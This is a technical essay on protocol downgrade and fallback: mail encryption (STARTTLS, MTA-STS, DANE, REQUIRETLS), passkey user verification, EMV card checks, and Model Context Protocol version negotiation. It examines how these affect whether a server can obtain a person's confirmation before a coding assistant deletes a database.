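Although the results so far suggest that mail software should refuse to continue without encryption, *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) argues against making that the general rule. Protocols that refuse to connect without full protection often end up providing none, because operators turn them off when users have trouble connecting. Full protection also requires each side to verify the other's identity, and no system for doing this covered the whole internet.

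Dukhovni therefore takes plain text as the baseline and counts any encryption as an improvement. Encryption without verified identities still defeats people who only listen, including those who collect traffic in bulk. To read the messages, they would have to interfere with connections, which takes more effort and is easier to notice. When TLS fails, the usual cause is incompatible software, so falling back to plain text is a reasonable trade-off for a system meant to protect only against listeners.

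For mail between servers, the 2015 measurements mostly support him. Between January 2014 and April 2015, the encrypted share of Gmail's incoming mail rose from 33% to 60%, and the share of its outgoing mail rose from 52% to 80%. A few large providers, such as Yahoo and Microsoft, accounted for much of the growth. These figures show that providers could add encryption one at a time without losing mail, though they don't prove that fallback caused the increase. If Gmail had required TLS in April 2015, it would have rejected about 40% of its incoming mail. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that providers could not fail closed until nearly every server supported STARTTLS.

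The claim that widespread interference is easy to notice is less well supported. Someone sending mail from Tunisia would have seen no sign of it. Researchers needed an internet-wide scan and the records of one of the largest mail providers to find the 41,405 servers, and they succeeded only because the devices left Xs behind.

The argument mostly fails for mail programs. A mail program connects to the same provider every day, and most providers can offer TLS from the start, so plain text is rarely the only alternative. The programs that chose plain text without looking for encryption also broke Dukhovni's own rule to use the most protection that both sides support.

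Dukhovni defends fallback, but he says that some data is too sensitive for it and that an explicit security policy always takes precedence. A company's rule that a person must confirm each deletion would be such a policy. He also expects the baseline to rise, because software could begin to require encryption once nearly all peers support it.

### TLS from the first byte

A client can tell that a missing `STARTTLS` line is a problem if it already knows that the server should support encryption. Four mechanisms provide this knowledge from outside the negotiation, and they differ mainly in where they store the requirement.

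Implicit TLS puts the requirement to encrypt in the mail program's settings. The client connects to a separate port where TLS starts with the first byte, so an attacker has no plain-text list of server features to alter. The usual ports are 465 for sending mail, 993 for IMAP and 995 for POP3. Standards bodies discouraged these ports for years because they wanted to upgrade connections on the existing ports to TLS, but the IETF reversed this advice in 2018 with RFC 8314.

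If the handshake fails on a port that requires TLS, no mail session starts, and the client fails closed unless its developers programmed it to try another port. The first contact is as safe as later ones if the user has the right settings and the client checks the server's certificate properly. But 19 of the 49 clients that Tang and colleagues tested accepted at least one certificate they should have rejected. Automatic detection also weakens the first contact, because an attacker can block the TLS port and wait for the client to try plain text. When the researchers reported such a problem to the maker of eM Client, the company replied that it assumed users set up their accounts on a safe network.

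Most of the academic mail servers in the study supported implicit TLS, though many also accepted unencrypted connections:

| Server type | Servers tested | Implicit TLS | STARTTLS | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 280 | 98% | 57% | 25% |
| POP3 | 129 | 98% | 50% | 38% |
| SMTP | 321 | 61% | 90% | 42% |

Poddebniak and colleagues recommend that mail programs use implicit TLS by default and that providers look for ways to retire STARTTLS on these connections. A flaw in a server's STARTTLS code could also endanger connections that use implicit TLS, because both services often use the same certificate.

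Implicit TLS doesn't solve the problem between mail servers, where STARTTLS is the only standard way to start encryption. A sending server may also be contacting a domain for the first time and have no settings for it. The other three mechanisms address this case. None of the three measurement studies counts how many domains use these mechanisms, but the studies show some of the obstacles.

### A policy fetched over HTTPS

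*SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018) specifies how a recipient's domain can publish its encryption requirement on a web server. The domain first adds a short record to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The record shows that a policy exists and identifies its current version. The sender then fetches the policy from a fixed address over HTTPS, which protects it from alteration. The policy lists the domain's mail servers, how strictly to apply the rules, and how long the sender may keep the policy, up to about a year.

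Before delivering a message, the sender checks that the receiving server is on the list, supports STARTTLS and has a valid certificate. What happens if a check fails depends on the policy's mode:

- In `enforce` mode, the sender MUST NOT deliver the message to that server. It tries the domain's other servers or waits and tries again. Before finally giving up, it has to check whether the domain has published a new policy.
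- In `testing` mode, the sender may deliver the message as if nothing were wrong. If both sides also support a separate reporting standard, it sends the domain a report of the failure.
- In `none` mode, the sender treats the domain as having no policy. A domain uses this mode to withdraw from MTA-STS cleanly.

Testing mode doesn't stop stripping, but it lets a domain's administrators see which deliveries `enforce` would block before they switch it on. This addresses Dukhovni's worry that operators will turn off a strict rule that breaks things.

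MTA-STS is weakest on first contact, before the sender has stored a copy of the domain's policy. If an attacker blocks the DNS answer at that point, the domain looks as if it has no policy, and the sender MUST deliver the mail as though the domain didn't use MTA-STS. Once the sender has a copy, it MUST apply it until it expires, even if later lookups fail. Margolis and colleagues therefore recommend long policy lifetimes, typically weeks or more, and suggest that senders refresh their copies about once a day. An attacker would then have to block every refresh for the policy's whole lifetime, and senders should warn their administrators when refreshes keep failing.

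Employees of Google, Microsoft, Comcast and Oath, then the owner of Yahoo, wrote the specification, so it had support from large providers from the start. Smaller domains may have to repair their certificates before they switch to `enforce`, because a domain with a bad certificate would lose mail from compliant senders. In 2015, only 34% of the domains with mail servers in Durumeric and colleagues' sample had a trusted certificate that matched the server's name. Tang and colleagues cite later research that found bad certificates on nearly a third of mail servers in general.

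### A policy in signed DNS

DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE) lets a domain require encryption by publishing a DNS record that identifies the key or certificate its mail server will use. The domain protects the record with DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS data. A sending server that supports DANE then delivers mail only if the receiving server offers TLS and proves its identity with that key or certificate. Otherwise, the sender tries another of the domain's servers or holds the message and tries again later.

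DANE also protects the first contact, because DNSSEC can prove that a record doesn't exist. A sender can therefore distinguish a domain that has no DANE record from one whose record an attacker has blocked. It falls back to ordinary STARTTLS if there is no record and delays the message if the record is blocked. A missing `STARTTLS` line doesn't allow this distinction, because the line is unsigned. Margolis and colleagues acknowledge this advantage over MTA-STS, which leaves a risk of downgrade so that domains can use it without DNSSEC. Where a domain has both, a sender MUST NOT let a successful MTA-STS check override a failed DANE check.

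DANE requires DNSSEC, which the recipient's domain has to deploy and the sender has to check. Durumeric and colleagues cite studies from around 2015 that found DNSSEC on less than 0.6% of .com and .net domains, but that figure is too old to show current use. Later studies cited by Tang and colleagues found that domains using DANE for mail often misconfigured it. These mistakes matter more when senders fail closed, because an outdated record can then block legitimate mail.

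### A requirement for one message

In MTA-STS and DANE, the recipient's domain decides whether senders must use encryption. REQUIRETLS, which the IETF published in 2019 as RFC 8689, lets the sender require it for a single message. The sending server adds the word `REQUIRETLS` to the command that introduces the message. It may then pass the message on only under these conditions:

- The connection uses TLS, and the receiving server's certificate is valid.
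- DNSSEC or an MTA-STS policy confirms that this server handles mail for the recipient's domain.
- The receiving server lists `REQUIRETLS` among its extensions after encryption has started, which means that it will apply the same rules when it forwards the message.

If a server on the route can't find a next server that meets these conditions, it returns the message to the sender with an error. An attacker who strips STARTTLS can therefore delay or block the message but can't read it, even the first time two servers connect. But one server that doesn't support the extension can also block delivery, even if it encrypts all its connections. Senders can't rely on REQUIRETLS for ordinary mail until most servers support it, and administrators have little reason to add support while few senders use it.

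RFC 8689 also lets a sender add the header `TLS-Required: No`, which asks servers to deliver a message even if it fails the recipient's TLS policy. This is useful for telling an administrator that their mail server's certificate has expired, since the policy might otherwise block the warning.

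## Passkeys and payment cards: negotiating whether a person was checked

Before a website lets someone in or a bank pays a shop, a device may check who is using it. Sign-in and card payment protocols negotiate whether and how the device does this, which is closer to negotiating human approval than negotiating encryption is. Passkeys and payment cards both allow a weaker check, or none, when a device can't perform the preferred one. They differ in how reliably the website or bank can find out which check took place.

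### User presence and user verification

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. An authenticator, such as a phone or a small USB security key, holds the private key, and the website stores the public key. When the user signs in, the website sends a random value called a challenge. The browser passes it to the authenticator, which signs it, and the website checks the signature. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standard for this exchange, known as WebAuthn. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) distinguishes two checks on the person:

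- User presence means that someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. Anyone's finger will do.
- User verification means that the authenticator checked a PIN, a password, a fingerprint or something similar. Its purpose is to tell one user from another.

The authenticator checks the PIN or fingerprint itself, so the website never receives either. The result tells the website only that the same user passed the check each time, not who that user is. People who share a device and its PIN count as one user.

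Every sign-in requires presence. For verification, the website picks one of three settings, and the result depends on the authenticator:

| Setting | Authenticator can verify the user | Authenticator cannot verify the user |
|---|---|---|
| Required | It must verify the user | The browser doesn't use it |
| Preferred (the default) | It must verify the user | It tests only for presence |
| Discouraged | The browser asks only for presence | The browser asks only for presence |

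### One sign-in under two settings

Suppose a developer signs in to a database company's website with an old security key that has a button but can't check a PIN or fingerprint. The website has chosen "preferred":

1. The website sends the challenge and the setting to the browser.
2. The browser finds that the key can't verify users, so it asks only for presence.
3. The developer touches the key. The key signs a response that reports presence but no verification.
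4. The website checks the signature and the report of presence. Because it didn't require verification, W3C's procedure tells it to ignore that part of the response, and the developer is in.

This sign-in fails open only because the key can't verify users. If it could, the browser would require verification even under "preferred", and a developer who refused would get an error. The setting therefore allows sign-in when the device can't verify the user, but not when the user refuses.

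Under "required", the browser doesn't send the request to this key. It waits for a suitable authenticator until time runs out or the developer cancels, then returns an error, so the sign-in fails closed. The browser uses the same error for many other causes, including a user changing their mind, so the website can't tell the developer that the key is the problem. MCP's separate error for a missing capability is more helpful.

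The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells federal agencies to request user verification as "preferred" and then check whether it took place. Under NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, a sign-in without user verification still counts, but as one factor instead of two, and the website asks for another factor if its policy requires two. For many approval steps, this seems a better model than simply failing open or failing closed, provided that the server has a second way to reach the person.

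WebAuthn also handles missing features more carefully than email does. A website can check which features the browser supports, and the result for each is true, false or absent. Absent means "unknown", whereas a missing `STARTTLS` line could mean several things. Designers of WebAuthn's optional extensions must also ensure that a program can ignore an extension without endangering the user's security or privacy. An approval step that protects a database could hardly meet that condition.

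### The signed flag

The authenticator reports both checks in a single byte of flags, one bit for presence and one for verification. This byte is part of the authenticator data, which also identifies the website and usually includes a counter. The browser separately assembles the client data, which contains the challenge and the website's address. The authenticator then computes

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)),

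where ‖ means that one string follows the other and SHA-256 is a hash function. Anyone who changes the verification flag on the way invalidates the signature, much as in TLS 1.3, where the server signs the handshake. An old response doesn't work either, because it contains an old challenge.

However, a valid signature only shows that the authenticator produced the response, which may truthfully report that no verification took place. The signed data also doesn't include the setting the website asked for, which reached the authenticator through the browser. A website that asks for "required" but checks only the signature relies on every browser to enforce the setting. W3C therefore tells websites to check the flag themselves. It writes the rules for websites, browsers and authenticators so that each is safe even if the others are faulty or hostile.

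The flag is also only as trustworthy as the authenticator that sets it. web.dev, Google's site for web developers, says a server can consider the flags genuine as long as the signature is valid. A valid signature does rule out changes in transit, but W3C points out that an authenticator may be software inside the browser, in which case its report is no more trustworthy than the browser's own. A website that wants more assurance can ask for attestation when the user registers the passkey. This is a statement, normally signed with a key from the manufacturer, about what kind of authenticator created the passkey.

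Attestation could help against misstatement, but many consumer products don't offer it. NIST advises agencies not to require it on public websites, because users would probably switch to sign-in methods that are easier to phish. Dukhovni makes a similar argument against always requiring encryption. NIST does recommend attestation for agencies' own staff, where the employer can choose the devices.

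### How a card and a terminal choose a check

Chip cards and payment terminals also negotiate whether to check the person paying. Most chip cards follow EMV, a standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) put the number of EMV cards at 12.8 billion in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless payments.

When a customer inserts a card, the terminal reads the card's policy, a list of acceptable checks in order of preference. It chooses one based on the amount, the type of payment and its own equipment. The UK cards that Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues examined in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010) listed a PIN first, then a signature, then no check. A terminal can skip a check it can't perform. For example, an unattended machine can't compare signatures, and some vending machines have no keypad.

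The list also specifies whether to try the next check or refuse the payment when a check fails. The bank that issues the card thus decides in advance where to fail open. It may have good reasons to allow a weaker check. UK banks issued signature-only cards to customers who couldn't remember a PIN or see well enough to enter one, because a strict PIN rule would have shut them out.

For contactless payments, whether the customer is checked depends more on the amount. Below a limit that varies by country and payment network, the terminal needs no check. Above it, the customer enters a PIN, signs, or uses a phone that checks a PIN, fingerprint or face. With Mastercard, the terminal chooses from what the card supports and sends the card the result. With Visa, the terminal indicates which checks it supports and whether it needs one, and the card either replies with the check it requires or reports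 that the phone has already done one.

The issuing bank isn't present for any of this. It receives a MAC that the card computes over the payment details with a key that only the card and the bank have. The terminal can't check this MAC and has to pass it on. Some cards also produce a digital signature, which the terminal can check.

### Two records of the same payment

Murdoch and colleagues found that the bank would approve a payment even when the card and the terminal had different records of whether the card had checked a PIN. They confirmed this on live terminals in shops. The cryptography protected the payment details, but nothing explicitly authenticated the result of the PIN check.

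"Chip and PIN is Broken" traces the problem to how EMV's designers divided the work. The banks designed their own MACs separately from the negotiation over how to check the customer, and no one party could collect all the relevant information. The designers also treated the results mainly as a list of possible failures, but the bank needed a record of what had happened. An empty list of failures doesn't show which check succeeded, or whether the card took part in it.

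The banks were already planning stronger card authentication, but it would not have helped, because it proves that the card is genuine and does not change how the person is checked. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that the card request the terminal's record of the check and include it in the MAC, so that the card and the bank could compare it with the card's own record. But this would have meant replacing cards, which takes years.

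UK rules already required terminals to send both records towards the bank, so banks could in principle have spotted the mismatch, but the successful tests showed that they didn't. Perhaps some of the data got lost between banks, or terminals filled it in so unreliably that comparing the records would have raised too many false alarms. Either way, the records gave no protection if nobody compared them, just as a flag gives none if the website ignores it.

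### A formal analysis of EMV

Ten years later, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020), in *The EMV Standard*, searched for such disagreements systematically. They modeled EMV in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds a sequence of messages that violates it. The model's adversary controls the connection between card and terminal, but not the one between terminal and bank.

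One of the main properties is agreement. In simplified form, for a terminal *T*, its partner *P* (the card or the bank) and a payment record *t*:

if *T* accepts *t* as a payment with *P*, then *P* took part in a payment with *T* and holds the same *t*.

Each record may count only once, and the property need not hold if an adversary has taken over one of the parties. A corresponding property applies when the bank accepts a payment. The record includes the card number, a payment counter, the MAC and the method used to check the customer. If the card's record lists one method and the terminal's another, agreement fails. This test is simpler than Bhargavan and colleagues' definition of downgrade security because it doesn't require working out which method the two sides should have chosen.

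The team analysed 40 configurations, of which 32 can complete a payment:

| Result | Inserted card | Visa contactless | Mastercard contactless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations that can complete a payment | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| All main properties hold | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Terminal and bank may disagree with the card about the check | 13 | 2 | 0 |

These figures count configurations, not payments, and some of the insecure configurations were already rare or hard to exploit. The most serious result concerned Visa contactless payments above the limit. In a widely used configuration, no cryptography protected the card's data about which check applied, so the terminal could accept a payment as though the customer had passed a check that never took place. The team confirmed this with their own cards on real terminals. Mastercard's cards authenticated the equivalent data, and every Mastercard configuration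 that could complete a larger payment was secure.

The repair used an option already in Visa's protocol. Terminals would request the card's digital signature for every payment, including those the bank approves online, and verify it before accepting the payment. Terminals would need a software update, but banks wouldn't have to replace modern cards, which can already produce the signature. Basin and colleagues proved that this repair restores agreement. To fix a separate weakness in offline payments, they recommended sending every payment to the bank for approval.

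None of the more than ten shop terminals tested used the secure configuration. That configuration may still be uncommon. Hofmeier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Visa payments usually involve either this signature or online approval, but rarely both. Visa designed its protocol to exchange few messages so that customers can take their cards away quickly. The companies involved may also make more money by accepting some fraudulent payments, since wrongly refusing valid ones drives customers away.

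### Evidence for whoever bears the loss

That calculation works less well when someone else pays for the mistakes. Under EMV's liability rules, banks could charge a disputed payment to the shop if the customer had signed, or to the customer if they had used a PIN. The record of how the customer was checked therefore determined who lost the money, but customers had little access to it.

Murdoch and colleagues helped a customer whose bank had refused to refund payments on a stolen card because its records indicated that someone had used the PIN. The customer obtained the shop's receipts, which happened to include the terminal's technical results. These showed that the shop had fallen back to a signature, and the bank paid. In another case, from 2009, the bank and an official adjudicator relied on the words "Verified by PIN" on a receipt. A terminal could print those words even if the card had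 never checked a PIN, so the researchers proposed that terminals print them only when the protocol could support the claim.

The party that bears the risk therefore needs evidence of which check took place, authenticated so that an intermediary can't change it undetected. The absence of a reported failure isn't enough. That party also has to compare the evidence with its own policy before it acts. If a tool call deletes a database, the database's owner bears the risk, so the owner's server would need something like WebAuthn's signed flag. An ordinary answer to an MCP question does not contain one.

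Even perfect evidence of this kind shows only that the check happened. W3C says a user consents by agreeing with what they are being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. It describes a passkey signature as an assertion that the user consented to a specific transaction, such as a purchase, but the flags record only whether the user was present and verified. The person checked may also not be the one the website expects, because some services let users share passkeys. NIST tells agencies to assume that members of the public may do so.

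A person can pass a valid check without knowing what they are approving. Murdoch and colleagues describe earlier research in which a customer entered the correct PIN for a small purchase and unknowingly authorised a much larger one elsewhere. Similarly, a developer's fingerprint could prove that the developer was present when the server requested approval to delete `project_old`, but not that they knew it held live customer records.

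## Model Context Protocol: falling back to an older protocol version

An MCP server can ask a developer to confirm a deletion only after it and the client agree on a protocol version that includes such questions. Each version has a date as its name. The current one, 2026-07-28, changed how the client and server agree on a version, so Model Context Protocol calls versions from that date on "modern" and those up to 2025-11-25 "legacy". A program that supports both is "dual-era". A dual-era client needs a rule for deciding that a server is too old for the modern version, much as browsers needed one when TLS handshakes failed.

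### The legacy handshake

A legacy connection opens with three messages, which Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) sets out:

1. The client sends `initialize` with a protocol version, a list of its capabilities and its name. The version SHOULD be the latest it supports.
2. The server answers with its own capabilities and a version. If it supports the client's version, it MUST return the same one. Otherwise it MUST return another version that it supports, which SHOULD be its latest.
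3. If the client supports the version in the answer, it sends a short `initialized` message and work begins. If not, it SHOULD disconnect.

Suppose a coding assistant offers 2025-11-25 to a database server that supports nothing newer than 2025-06-18. The server replies with 2025-06-18, and the connection continues under that version without a retry. Unlike a TLS server, which picks the highest version both sides share, an MCP server that doesn't support the offered version replies with its latest. Two programs can therefore fail to connect even though both support an older version.

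The capabilities negotiated in the handshake apply to the whole session, and both sides MUST use only those. The handshake has no equivalent of the Finished check in TLS.

### A version in every request

In the modern version, every request states its protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field called `_meta`, and the server accepts or rejects each request without reference to earlier ones. As the Model Context Protocol project explained when it released the version, this lets an operator run many copies of a server and have any copy handle any request, without shared storage.

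Over HTTP, the client states the version in a header as well as in the request body. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server MUST reject a request if the two give different versions. Otherwise, a machine that routes traffic by the header could use one version while the server behind it uses another.

If a server doesn't recognise the requested version, or its operator has chosen not to support that version, the server MUST return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` listing the versions it does support. The client SHOULD then retry with a version from the list, or tell the user that none is compatible. This retry follows an explicit response from the server, unlike a browser's retry in TLS.

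A client can also call `server/discover` before its first real request to get the server's supported versions, capabilities and identity. Every modern server MUST implement this call, but clients MAY skip it.

### Which programs can connect

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* lists the expected result for most client-server pairs. It leaves out the pairing of a dual-era server with a modern or dual-era client, but those results follow from its rule that such a server adapts to how the client opens communication.

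| | Modern server | Dual-era server | Legacy server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern client | Works | Works, using the modern version | Fails |
| Dual-era client | Works | Works, using the modern version | Falls back to the handshake |
| Legacy client | Fails | Works, using a legacy version | Works |

A legacy client's attempt to connect to a modern server fails outright, because the server rejects the unsupported `initialize` request and the client cannot move up to a newer version. The server SHOULD name its supported versions in the error, because this may be the only explanation the client can show its user.

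A modern client with a legacy server fails less predictably. The server may return an implementation-specific error or not answer at all. It may also carry out the request, since tool calls have the same name in both eras and some legacy servers don't check that a handshake came first. Such a server could run a call to `delete_database` without having received the list of capabilities that legacy servers get from the handshake. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) therefore recommends that even clients without a fallback begin with `server/discover` on local connections. Legacy versions have no call by that name, so the client gets a definite failure before it sends any tool calls.

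### Recognising a modern server

How a dual-era client tests for a modern server depends on the connection. Over standard input and output (stdio), where the client starts the server as a separate process on the same machine, the client SHOULD send `server/discover` first. Over HTTP, it MAY simply try a modern request.

The client treats a server as modern only if it receives a successful modern reply or an error it recognises as belonging to the modern version, such as `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError`. After such an error, the client stays with the modern version and corrects its request. Otherwise, it treats the server as legacy and falls back to `initialize`. On a local connection, it also falls back if the server doesn't reply within a reasonable timeout.

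The rule requires evidence that a server is modern because old servers don't fail uniformly. Their error codes vary, and some servers don't respond at all, so the client MUST NOT wait for one particular code before it falls back. MCP's maintainers could make only the modern errors uniform. According to Model Context Protocol, they reserved a range of error codes for the specification and moved the new errors there from a range where existing software had already assigned its own meanings.

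Over HTTP, the client SHOULD read the body of a "400 Bad Request" response before deciding whether to fall back to an older version. Modern servers return that status both for an unsupported version and when the client lacks a capability that the request needs. A server that refuses to delete a database because the client can't show a confirmation question may therefore return the same status as an old server that didn't understand the request. The error in the body distinguishes the two cases, so a client that follows the rule doesn't fall back after such a refusal.

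### The TypeScript library's policy

Most of these rules leave room for judgement, and developers usually inherit that judgement from a software library. MCP's official TypeScript library has one of the more detailed policies. A client can use three modes, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*:

- Legacy mode, the default, opens with the old handshake and never tries the modern version.
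- Automatic mode sends `server/discover` and falls back to the handshake if the server appears to be legacy.
- Pinned mode names one modern version. The client still sends `server/discover`, but if the server doesn't offer that version, the connection fails.

A developer can also remove the fallback from automatic mode by leaving every legacy version out of the client's list of supported versions.

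In automatic mode, the library distinguishes between answers that say something about the server's version and answers that don't:

| Response to `server/discover` | Local connection | HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| A valid result | Modern | Modern |
| An MCP error that isn't a recognised modern one | Fall back | Fall back |
| Silence until the timeout | Fall back | Connection fails |
| The process exits or the connection closes | Fall back | Connection fails |
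| Status 401 or 403 (not signed in, or not allowed) | Does not arise | Sign-in process or authorisation error |
| Status in the 500s (server failure) | Does not arise | Connection fails |
| A success status with an unusable body | Does not arise | Connection fails |

The library treats a missing reply differently on local and HTTP connections because the likely causes differ. Some old local servers never answer a request that arrives before `initialize`, and others shut down when they receive one. The library therefore sends its first request to a spare copy of the server, which it discards afterwards. Over HTTP, a missing reply more often means that the server is down, and falling back would misreport it as an old server.

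The client doesn't choose a protocol version based on an authentication failure, because the program that checks credentials usually responds before the MCP software receives the request. After the user signs in, the client repeats the request and gets a response that concerns the version. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* acknowledges that a few systems might reject `server/discover` with a 403 but accept `initialize`. The library won't fall back for these systems either, so the operator has to fix the access rules. Nor does the client choose a version based on a 5xx error, which shows only that something broke.

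This is stricter than the specification, which treats anything except a recognised modern answer as a sign of a legacy server. The one deliberate exception is for a client running in a web browser, which falls back when the browser blocks its query under the rules on requests to other sites, because many older servers don't yet permit the new headers. The browser hides the details of such errors, so the library accepts weak evidence of a legacy server for the sake of compatibility.

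These precautions don't apply by default, because the default mode never sends the version query. A developer can therefore install the newest library, connect to a modern server and still use a legacy version. Model Context Protocol advises developers of command-line tools to keep this default, because an old server that doesn't reply would delay every connection for the full timeout. Its own debugging tool also defaults to legacy, partly because, as Model Context Protocol explains, an extra request would clutter the traffic log that the developer wants to read. These reasons are sound for such tools but weaker for a coding assistant that stays connected all day.

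Other official libraries differ. Automatic mode is the default in the Python library (Model Context Protocol, *Protocol versions*) and the Ruby library (Model Context Protocol, *Protocol Versions*). A pinned TypeScript client checks that the server offers the pinned version, whereas a pinned Python client sends nothing to check this and relies on the developer to know. Anyone who relies on pinning to rule out old servers therefore needs to know which library the client uses.

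The TypeScript library's server also accepts legacy clients by default. Model Context Protocol's *Support legacy clients* describes the option `legacy: 'reject'`, which makes an HTTP server answer `initialize` with status 400 and an error that lists 2026-07-28 as the only supported version. With this option, a local server returns the same error but keeps the connection open so the client can retry with a modern request. The option is the server's counterpart to a pinned client, and it rejects every client that does not support the modern version.

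### Results that outlive an upgrade

Repeating the test for every connection takes time, so under MCP, clients SHOULD remember the result for as long as a local server process runs, or for a given web address. They MAY keep it across restarts and test again if it proves wrong.

That last condition works in only one direction. If a client has recorded a server as modern and the server no longer is, the first request fails and exposes the change. If the client has recorded a server as legacy and the operator has since made that server dual-era, the handshake still succeeds, so no failure prompts the client to test again. Model Context Protocol's *Gateways and worker fleets* warns that such a result "succeeds silently forever".

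The remedy is to store the date with the result and discard it after a set period. The guide's sample code uses 24 hours. It counts one call to `server/discover` on the first connection, none on the second, and one more after the period has passed. The library doesn't enforce a limit, so the host's developer has to choose one. If many short-lived clients share one stored result, a single stale entry keeps all of them on the old version until it is discarded.

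MTA-STS, the mail policy that senders fetch over HTTPS, also depends on cached results. A mail sender caches the fact that a domain requires encryption, so an outdated entry makes the sender too strict, and someone notices the undelivered mail. In MCP, an outdated legacy entry makes the client too lenient without causing a visible failure.

### How this differs from RFC 7507

Under RFC 7507, TLS clients could still retry after an unexplained failure, because their fallback signal let the server refuse an unnecessary retry. MCP servers have no such check, so more depends on how the client interprets the first failure. Over HTTP, the TypeScript library is cautious and reports most unexplained failures as errors. On local connections, it still falls back if the server doesn't respond. This is easier to defend than the browser's behaviour was, since the client launched the server itself and no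 network lies between them, but the client still can't tell from silence whether a server is old or just slow.

TLS and MCP also differ in how they correct a client's outdated record of the version a server supports. If a TLS client that sends the signal keeps using an old version after the server is upgraded, the server rejects the next connection, which exposes the error, unless the client is resuming an earlier session. In MCP, only the age limit on the stored result can correct the error, and that limit is optional.

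The widest gap is that the MCP handshake has no field equivalent to the TLS signal, which tells the server that the client supports a better version than it is offering. A dual-era client that falls back sends `initialize` like any legacy client, so the server can't distinguish it from a client that supports only legacy versions. The handshake also can't return the client to the modern version. If a client names 2026-07-28 in `initialize`, the TypeScript, Python and Ruby libraries all answer with the latest legacy version.

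An operator can therefore serve all legacy clients or refuse them all. A server that implements RFC 7507 can also refuse only the clients that could use a newer version. MCP could probably add a similar fallback marker. The client that sends it and the server that acts on it would both be recent software, and the 2025-11-25 version already reserves a prefix in `_meta` for MCP's own use, so a marker there shouldn't disturb old servers that follow the specification. The marker would also expose stale results, whereas the age limit only restricts how old they can get. Like the rest of the handshake, the marker would depend on TLS to arrive intact.

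The IETF withdrew TLS 1.0 and 1.1, but no version of the Model Context Protocol has been withdrawn yet. Its past versions are labeled "final", which means their text won't change, and programs may continue to support them.

### What an older version does to approval

The version matters to an approval step because MCP acquired its means of asking the user in stages:

| Version | What a server can use to ask the user |
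|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 and 2025-03-26 | No elicitation |
| 2025-06-18 | Elicitation through a form that the client shows |
| 2025-11-25 | Elicitation through a form, or through a web page that the user opens (URL mode) |
| 2026-07-28 | Both kinds, which the server now returns as the result of a call |

The effect of a fallback depends on which version the session ends up using. At 2025-11-25, the database server can still ask for confirmation in either way if the client supports both. At 2025-06-18, it can no longer use the web page, which could be the only acceptable method if the company wants its staff to confirm deletions on its own site. In earlier versions, the server can't ask at all, and only the host's own prompt remains. Under one compatibility rule, a server that supports very old clients MAY treat an HTTP request without a version header as 2025-03-26, which is one of these earlier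 versions.

Even when the older protocol version supports the question, the server may be unable to send it. A legacy server sends the question to the client as a separate request during the call, rather than returning it as a result, and this requires a live session. The TypeScript library lets developers write only the modern form and converts it for legacy clients. But by default, its HTTP server handles each legacy request separately and keeps no session, so it has neither the client's list of capabilities nor a channel for sending the question.

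Two default settings can together block a confirmation question. Suppose the coding assistant and the database server both use the current TypeScript library and both have code for confirmation questions. By default, the assistant's client opens with the legacy handshake, and the server accepts it without a session. When the developer asks for the deletion, the server can't send the confirmation question, although it could have if the client had been in automatic mode. This is a downgrade by the definition used here, even though there is no attacker and both programs support the feature.

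The library fails closed in this case. The conversion ends in a refusal, and the tool call returns an error without deleting anything. If the server is set to send only plain JSON replies, the question never reaches the client, and the call fails after ten minutes. Both outcomes protect the database, but only if the server's code always asks before deleting. If the code instead checks whether the client can show questions and continues when it can't, the same fallback leads to a deletion that nobody confirmed.

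A newer protocol version isn't automatically safer for approval, though. Server code that sends questions the old way doesn't work over a modern connection. In the TypeScript library, the attempt causes an error before anything leaves the server. According to the Python guide, developers should choose legacy mode if they want the client to receive questions as requests from the server. If a server hasn't been updated, confirmation may work only in the older version.

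Refusing all legacy clients is therefore a crude way to protect an approval step. The TypeScript library also gives the server's code the era of each HTTP request, so a developer could keep harmless tools available to everyone and offer `delete_database` only to modern clients. That would disrupt fewer users, but it would still deny the tool to a 2025-11-25 client with a live session and a person at the screen, while offering it to a modern client that runs unattended. The client's list of capabilities is a better, though incomplete, indication of whether a person can approve the action.

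## Model Context Protocol: how a server asks the user for confirmation

A modern client declares that it can ask the user questions by including an `elicitation` entry in the capabilities list it sends with every request. The client must send the list even if it is empty, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to reject any request without the list as malformed.

### One confirmation, message by message

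Suppose the developer's coding assistant has again picked `delete_database` for `project_old`, and both client and server use version 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange, which takes two separate calls:

1. The client sends `tools/call` as request 7, with the tool's name, the argument `project_old` and its capabilities, which include `elicitation`.
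2. The server looks up the database and finds live customer records. Instead of deleting, it returns a result of type `input_required` that contains the question and a state token, a string in the field `requestState`. Request 7 is now over.
3. The host shows the developer the question, and the client collects the answer.
4. The client repeats the call as request 8, adding the answer and an exact copy of the token.
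5. The server checks both, deletes the database and returns a result of type `complete`.

The main part of the server's result in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "project_old holds 48,210 customer records. Delete it?",
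        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "v1.8f3a..."
}
```

In step 4, the client adds these fields to the original call:

```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_delete": { "action": "accept", "content": { "confirm": true } }
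  },
  "requestState": "v1.8f3a..."
}
```

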